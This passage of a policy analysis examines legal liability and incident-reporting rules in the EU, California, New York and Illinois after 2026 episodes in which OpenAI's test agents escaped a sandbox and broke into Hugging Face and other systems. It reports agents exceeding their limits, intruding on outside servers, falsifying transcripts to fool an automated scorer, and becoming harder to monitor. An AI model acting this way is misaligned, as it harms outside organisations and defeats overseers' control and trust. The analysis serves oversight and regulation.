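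The bigger obstacle to a lawsuit is showing damage that a court would compensate. Services Australia spent staff time on investigation and repairs, but the statistics the agent took have since become public. The State Department never processed the forms it received. In negligence cases, courts are often reluctant to compensate financial losses that involve no injury or property damage, so many victims of an intrusion would spend more on a lawsuit than they could recover.

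The lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach concerns a much larger intrusion, and the evidence is unusually good. If the case depends on negligence, OpenAI's own technical report will be important, because it records that staff let the hacking test continue after the June alert. OpenAI could reply that the agents exploited flaws that even the software's maker did not know about. A judge might accept this as a defence of the sandbox, but it does not explain the decision to continue the test. The judge would also have to decide whether a company that runs AI agents owes a duty of care to every organisation those agents could reach over the internet.

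OpenAI published that report voluntarily. If detailed disclosures mainly help claimants, other companies' lawyers will advise publishing less. A legal duty to investigate and report would weaken the incentive to withhold details, because companies would also be penalized for staying silent.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

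Proving a defect in an AI model could be very hard for someone with no access to it. The directive therefore allows a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

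If a consumer's AI agent deletes a family's photographs while tidying a computer, the family could claim under the directive, which covers the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It also covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property.

The directive would have done little for the outsiders in this year's episodes, even if all of them had been in Europe. Only natural persons can claim compensation, which excludes companies, police departments and government agencies. An experimental model that a developer uses only internally is also unlikely to count as a product on the market. Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier provides it outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical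 knowledge, though member states may restrict this defence. AI developers may try to use it often, because nobody fully understands how their models work. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so businesses seeking compensation for an intrusion depend mostly on national law.

### Strict liability for what agents do

A legislature could go further and make the operator of an AI agent pay for the damage it does to outsiders, even if the operator was careful. Common law already imposes this rule, called strict liability, for some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. If a construction company's explosives break a neighbour's windows, the neighbour does not have to show that the company used them carelessly.

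The argument for strict liability is that the outsider did not agree to the risk and usually gets nothing from the test. The company decides how many agents to run, what they can reach and how closely to watch them, and it holds the records. In a negligence case, the outsider has to identify a precaution the company should have taken, which is difficult when even experts disagree about what works. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless, so it has a reason to look for precautions that a court would not have thought of. It also has a reason to ask whether it needs to run a risky test at all, which courts rarely consider in negligence cases.

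The main objection to strict liability is that even careful companies would have to pay for accidents, so they would test their models less. Society benefits when a company discovers before release that its model can hack, but the company would bear the whole cost of an accident during the test. A large developer can absorb that cost more easily than a university or a small testing firm, so strict liability could also reduce independent testing, which is already scarce.

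This is a good reason to limit strict liability, though not to reject it. It could apply only when an agent enters someone else's system without permission or submits false information to them, and only to whoever was running the agent. A university that tests models in an isolated laboratory would face little extra risk, and a company would not be liable if someone else misused its open-weight model. A developer could also agree to cover the losses of the testers it hires. Under these rules, whoever was running the agent would have owed little for most of this year's episodes, because the damage was small.

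The same fact limits what strict liability can achieve. Paying for some staff time at Services Australia would hardly change how OpenAI trains its models. At the other extreme, damage on a national scale could exceed what any company can pay. Compulsory insurance would help with large losses that insurers are willing to cover. Near misses need penalties that do not depend on damage, such as a fine for each day a company knows about an intrusion and does not report it.

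Outsiders cannot be compensated for an intrusion if they never learn of it, or learn too late to sue. A legislature could start the time limit for claims on the day the company notifies the outsider, so that the limit could not expire while the company stayed silent.

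## The European Union's AI Act and its first enforcement

The European Union has had safety duties for AI companies in force since 2 August 2025, while Australia is still drafting its own. These duties are part of the AI Act, a 2024 law that also regulates particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its power to fine violators took effect a year after the rules did, on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

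### Which models carry "systemic risk"

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it trained and tested the model, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

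Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes them when a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train the model. For a standard language model, a common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's numerical weights, and the tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion would raise the total to 1.8 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

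*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, which is useful because the threshold doesn't count the computing a model does while answering. The threshold is the technical detail most likely to become outdated, but it is also one of the easiest parts of the law to update because the Commission can change it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

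### The duties and the Commission's powers

Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces in its current wording, gives developers of these models four extra duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
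- protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

An open-weight model gets no exemption from these duties, although smaller open models escape some of the general paperwork.

The Commission's mildest power is to request documents and information under Article 91. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect or incomplete answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with the help of outside experts, and the Commission can request access to the model and its source code. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the developer's answers were sufficient.

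Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The general power to make a developer comply refers to Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation and legal representatives, but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission apparently has to evaluate a model and find a serious and substantiated concern before it can demand better safeguards. The text sets no such precondition for a recall, though a recall must be "necessary and appropriate".

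The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that it neither instructed nor foresaw the attack on Hugging Face. That would counter a charge of intent, but the June alert, which did not stop the tests, would still be evidence of negligence.

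### How the Code of Practice fills in the detail

Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how secure a sandbox must be. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies much of this detail. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), describes one way to comply, and a company that follows it can rely on it as evidence of compliance. Other companies must show the European Commission that their own methods are adequate. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed the code. OpenAI is one of them, while Meta declined in 2025.

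A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it manages systemic risks. For each model, it then identifies the risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that a developer must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

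The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals among the possible sources. A developer therefore has to look for these tendencies, even if it considers loss of control speculative, and report its findings to the AI Office when the model goes on the market.

But developers decide for themselves how much of this risk is acceptable. The Code asks them to define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For instance, a developer might define a tier as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and promise not to release a model that reaches it until certain safeguards work. Developers must justify their tiers and leave a margin for error. The Code sets no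 maximum probability of disaster and no minimum test score, so two developers could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

The Code is much more specific about reporting. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm that the model directly or indirectly caused:

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
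| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a serious incident runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, the template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay.

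The Code sets no deadline for a loss of control as such. An agent that ignores its operator but causes no damage falls under a risk that the developer must assess, but it may not fit any row of the table. The closest match is a model that copies its own weights to an outside system, which the Code treats as a cybersecurity breach.

### The missing technical standards

Developers can rely on the Code until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical document that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers unless the authorities show otherwise.

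No harmonised standard for Article 55 exists yet. The standards the Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC in 2023 are for "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. They cover areas such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The two bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. That October they released a first draft, on quality management, for public comment and adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

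Even these standards are easier to write than a standard for general-purpose models would be. Such models have no fixed list of tasks to test, so a standard for them could mostly just prescribe how to look for problems, as the Code already does.

The delay was one of the main reasons for the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in summer 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, to August 2028. It also gave the AI Office more responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include most of OpenAI's agents. The safety duties in Article 55 stayed the same, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on schedule. The EU is enforcing its rules for the most powerful models, where technical knowledge is weakest, before its rules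 for high-risk uses such as recruitment software.

### Who has the knowledge to write a standard

The Code draws heavily on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published, which tied safeguards to levels of capability. The Code made this approach a general expectation. The companies did not write the Code themselves, however. The chairs who led the drafting describe themselves, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would make leading companies' practices safer, and it has probably raised the minimum standard for companies that had no framework.

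In September 2026, as governments scrutinised the summer's hacking incidents, leading companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic pushed for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

A standard based on what developers normally do also includes their mistakes. A committee of company engineers writing one in June might well have considered it normal to run hacking tests without chain-of-thought monitoring, as OpenAI did. The committee members would also have a conflict of interest, because a strict standard would delay their own products.

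Developers reply that nobody else knows enough, and there is a good deal of truth in that. Only a few companies have trained models of this kind. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, including just over 40 in its safety unit. Until August, the Office could not require developers to give it access to a model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI had offered access while EU institutions were still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.

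However, part of this ignorance comes from lack of access, and greater access could reduce it. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach discovered falsified transcripts within six days on site. More importantly, technical knowledge does not determine how much risk the public should accept. Engineers at Anthropic may know best how to test whether a model can break into a network, but they have no special authority to decide what chance of a successful break-in Europeans should accept. It would be sensible for developers to propose the test methods and for a public body to set the acceptance criteria and repeat a sample of the tests.

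*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil-society groups make a similar case for checking. The groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. This is less ambitious than writing the standard from scratch, and 40 specialists could start on it.

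### Was the Hugging Face breach a "serious incident"?

The duty to report under Article 55 depends on the definition in Article 3. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

1. someone's death or serious harm to their health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
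4. serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the same definition for high-risk systems, so it is only a guide for general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that an indirect causal link is enough under the draft. For example, if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it, the system has contributed to the patient's injury. On this reading, OpenAI's incident would not fall outside the definition merely because its agents exploited a weakness in someone else's software.

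Nobody has reported a death or injury from the breach, so it does not meet the health criterion. It does not meet the infrastructure criterion either, even if part of Hugging Face's service counts as critical infrastructure, as a lawyer might argue because many AI developers depend on it. The disruption must be both serious and irreversible, and the company shut the agents out within days and continued to operate.

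Fundamental rights are a more promising basis. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and the agents copied credentials and some data. If these included information about people in Europe, the intrusion may have breached data-protection law. To decide this, the AI Office would need to know whose data the agents took and which company had broken which obligation.

Whether the incident caused serious harm to property is arguable. Hugging Face had to secure its servers and replace stolen credentials, and the agents had altered some of its code. But copying a file leaves the original where it was, and it is uncertain whether staff time and repair costs amount to serious harm.

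In a Lawfare analysis, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This seems right, because the definition is based on damage, and the damage an escaped agent does depends partly on what happens to be on the server. Under the fundamental-rights part of the definition, the case for a report would be much weaker if the agents had broken into just as many servers but found only source code, although their behaviour would have been equally alarming.

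The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event far better, but it applies only to signatories, and a voluntary code cannot add a fifth category to those in the Act. OpenAI seems to have acted quickly once it made the connection. An official quoted by Euronext said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before going public. For OpenAI, that means no later than 21 July, the day after it made the connection.

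### The dispute over research and testing

The definition matters only if the Act applied to the test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exception applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, carried out to gather data. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even though Hugging Face's servers were real, because OpenAI had intended the test to stay contained.

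A better argument for applying the Act is that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. An exemption for work done before a model's release can hardly cover it. The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes indirect contributions, which would weaken any defense by OpenAI that this model's share was small.

The duties might also extend to the research model if it came from the same large initial training run as a released one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds on such a run as part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to settle whether the duties apply.

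The recitals, which explain the Act at its start, also support a broad reading. Under Recital 115, companies should report a serious incident caused by the "development or use" of a systemic-risk model. Recital 97 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) exempts companies from the duties for a model they use purely internally, but only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. It adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, therefore warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Although recitals help judges interpret a law, they cannot override its articles, and the wording of Article 2(8) is fairly clear.

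On balance, OpenAI would have trouble using the exemption for this breach, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released. A developer that tested only unreleased models would have a much stronger defence. This is a poor result, since unreleased models are often the most capable and the least safeguarded. The EU could fix it by ending the exemption once an agent affects a system outside the test. Ordinary laboratory research would remain exempt, and nobody would have to argue about whether an escape counts as a test.

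### RubyGems and other incidents without clear damage

In September the Commission faced an incident that was harder to classify. Independent security researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

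Whether OpenAI should have filed a report depends on the disputed facts. If the agents only downloaded public files, the incident meets none of the definition's four criteria. If they broke into the registry, the Code's five-day rule could apply, and the Act might too, depending on what they did there. If they tried to break in and failed, that would be a near miss, which the definition does not cover. At present, the company that would have to report also decides which description is correct.

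Fischer and Presta write that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such events. EU law requires some reports, but their description is fair for incidents without measurable damage.

The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board is another example, and accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on or before 7 September that a report had arrived but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's confirmation is the stronger evidence because it comes from a named official at the body that receives such reports. He also said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about remedies.

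Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the wiki "without undue delay" or only after journalists had found out. The Next Web points out that it is also unclear which obligation the report was meant to meet, because nobody has shown measurable harm and the Code sets no deadline for reporting harmless misbehaviour. The simplest fix would be a separate category, with lighter reporting requirements, for agents that breach their operator's limits outside the test environment. A short notice within a month would be enough to reveal a pattern without overloading 40 specialists with paperwork.

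### From information requests to possible investigations

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The responses give the AI Office a basis for comparing developers, which it could previously do only with information they chose to publish or share. Because the requests went to so many companies, they are not an accusation against any of them.

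OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their incidents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 14 October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said publicly that the office had begun to enforce the rules. She said its requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, but did not name the companies. Days earlier she had told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

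The change from voluntary documents to formal requests under Article 91 means that a company risks a fine, rather than just embarrassment, for an incomplete answer. The Commission could therefore penalise a misleading answer about the July breach even if the research exemption covered the breach itself, although the company would surely dispute whether the request was lawful.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Uuk cites a spokesperson who said the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which would weaken OpenAI's new safeguards.

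These requests were an investigation in the everyday sense, and several headlines called them one, but they did not open formal proceedings. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open such proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal investigation, finding or fine.

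People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory avoids some of the difficulty with the definition of a serious incident, because the duty to assess risks applies before anyone is harmed and expressly covers risks from a model's development. The research exemption could still apply, and lawyers have already raised it against the Commission.

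The timing also favours the companies. OpenAI already had duties under the Act in July, but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so OpenAI could argue that a penalty for the break-in would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it examined conduct after 2 August, such as whether the companies' current risk assessments take account of the break-in.

If a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding under Article 93 and close the case without a fine. For example, OpenAI can currently drop its new rule on pausing tests after severe alerts at any time. If the Commission made the rule binding, OpenAI would need the Commission's agreement to change it.

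## Incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first law in the United States to require AI developers to report dangerous incidents. New York and Illinois have since adopted its definition of a reportable incident. California officials concluded that OpenAI, which is based in the state, did not have to report the Hugging Face breach, though it is debatable whether European law required a report.

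### What SB 53 requires

California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, though it includes the computing used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of models currently exceed the computing threshold, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

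Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects the model's weights and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that such a model evades oversight. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can satisfy it by publishing and following a framework that promises little.

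The framework covers "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

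All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

1. *Weight theft*: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes or copying, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. *Catastrophic harm*: harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk materialises.
3. *Loss of control*: loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
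4. *Deception*: a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The developer must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the office must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

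The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York began with a broader law. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It could also cover "events that haven't yet led to harm", a spokesman for one of the legislators who wrote it said in San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act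 in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then replaced most of the act with California's wording.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three laws now define a critical safety incident in the same way and have the same 24-hour rule for emergencies, but they differ in other respects:

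| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
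| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

Illinois's biggest addition is an independent audit. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor with no financial interest in them, give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the findings. The audit covers the safety framework and related disclosures, not the duty to report incidents, but the framework must explain how the company identifies incidents. An auditor could therefore discover that a developer has no working process for identifying them.

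The most important difference in New York's law is that it gives a new office the power to make rules. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The office might therefore be able to require reports of near misses without a new law. Developers will also pay for the office, so it need not compete with other public services for money.

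California has no equivalent power. Newsom's spokeswoman defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the only definitions it requires officials to review each year are those of the models and developers it covers, and they can only recommend changes. Lowering the threshold for reporting an incident would take another act of the legislature.

### Why the Hugging Face breach did not qualify

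At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), a Mission Local article, also quotes a spokesperson for the office, who said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Three of the four categories are easy to rule out. Weight theft would require someone to have taken or tampered with a frontier model's weights, whereas the agents are known to have copied credentials, private code and some data. The category also covers only theft or tampering that "results in death or bodily injury", so even stealing OpenAI's best model would not have been enough on its own. The loss-of-control category has the same injury requirement, which excludes the breach even though OpenAI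 had clearly lost control.

The incident comes closer to the catastrophic-harm category because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is a kind of conduct the law lists. But nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Only the deception category requires no injury or damage. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined its wording in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) and found every part uncertain. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because they might only have used every available means to finish the task. The exemption for tests probably did not apply, since ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. The hardest part to satisfy was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because a breach with limited damage falls far short of mass harm, and nearly any improvement in a model's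 abilities raises the risk somewhat.

The case for a report grew stronger on 26 August, 16 days after Snow's testimony, when the outside investigators revealed that agents had falsified transcripts. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control, and the breach involved both. Both Snow's conclusion and the opposite one are defensible.

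OpenAI could still face consequences under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the breach, and the duty to follow a published safety framework applies whether or not there was a reportable incident.

Lawmakers set the high threshold as a compromise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed that bill, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

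According to Fischer and Presta, no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the three states' definition by the end of November.

### The case for reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

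Near misses like United's are useful because they usually have the same causes as accidents and happen far more often. In 1931 the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich estimated that there were 300 harmless accidents for every one that caused a major injury. Later researchers could not verify his data, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio for AI, but near misses are useful even if the exact ratio is unknown. How much damage an escaped agent does is partly luck, so a law that requires reports only after an injury excludes harmless escapes that regulators could learn from before anyone is hurt.

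*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so. Arnold and Llerena also want reports of events that reveal a security failure, advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or something unexpected. They criticize current law for making a developer decide whether an event involved deception or increased catastrophic risk before it has any duty to report, because the developer often cannot know this until someone has investigated the event.

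OpenAI's timeline suggests what a lower reporting threshold might have achieved. If the activity behind the 27 June alert had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, a day after they entered. A near-miss rule therefore needs a short deadline if it is to prevent the next event as well as record it.

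A report might well have failed to stop the attack. The staff who investigated the alert thought the test could continue, and a state official reading a short summary would probably not have judged the alert any better. Preparing the report was more likely to have helped inside the company, because it might have brought the warning to the security leaders who had missed it.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

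In September 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI, a research group that studies how to govern AI, proposed changes to the American state laws and the EU's rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
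4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early and candid reports by piloting legal protection for companies that make them;
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out and share the lessons across the industry.

Extending incident reporting to training and internal use would change less in the three states than in Europe, because the state laws have no general exemption for research and the states' report forms include a question about internal use. The state laws did not cover the Hugging Face breach because the harm was not severe enough, so extending them to near misses would be the most important change.

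A lower threshold would not solve the problems that the recommendations on attribution and data address. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents were attacking it, and a developer cannot report an incident it has not linked to its own agents. OpenAI had removed the first message board before anyone knew investigators would want it, so a duty to preserve data would have to start with the first alert rather than the official report.

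More companies could learn from incident reports if officials shared the lessons. But the three states' laws keep individual reports confidential and do not require officials to warn other developers. United's warning in 1974 similarly failed to reach other airlines.

### Testing the objections against aviation

Aviation shows that a large number of near-miss reports can be manageable, although some lawmakers and companies worry that a near-miss rule for AI would bury officials in trivial ones. After the TWA crash, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others now send it roughly 100,000 reports a year. The United States has about 1,200 to 1,400 civil aviation accidents a year, most in small private aircraft, so there are more than 70 reports for every accident. NASA's analysts screen the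 reports, send alerts about urgent hazards and study only some reports in full.

A badly drafted rule could lead AI developers to file even more reports. OpenAI has reviewed billions of training and test runs. If only one run in a million breached a limit, a billion runs would produce 1,000 events, many as minor as an agent opening the wrong file. Aviation deals with this problem by separating serious events from the rest. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain dangerous incidents, while reporting most lesser events to NASA is voluntary.

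An AI law could do the same. For example, developers might have 72 hours to report an agent that had entered an outsider's system or disabled its monitoring, but could list smaller breaches in a quarterly summary. Large developers already have to send California summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months, so the extra paperwork would be modest. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports, partly because they let a company concentrate on stopping an incident while it is happening.

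Unclear definitions are a more serious problem. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) warn that transparency will be unreliable without standards for reporting AI incidents. But the existing laws are also unclear, as the dispute over deception shows. The aviation rules avoid much of this difficulty by listing events that a crew can observe, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, so nobody has to decide whether a fire "materially increased" the risk of a crash. Equivalent AI events would include an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox that was supposed to block access, or using a password that its operator had not given it. The federal government's definition of a near miss could be a starting point for events not on such a list.

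Writing a report costs little compared with investigating the event, which a responsible developer would do anyway. Companies probably fear more that a report will lead to lawsuits or bad publicity. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and legal protection for candid reports is one way to address this.

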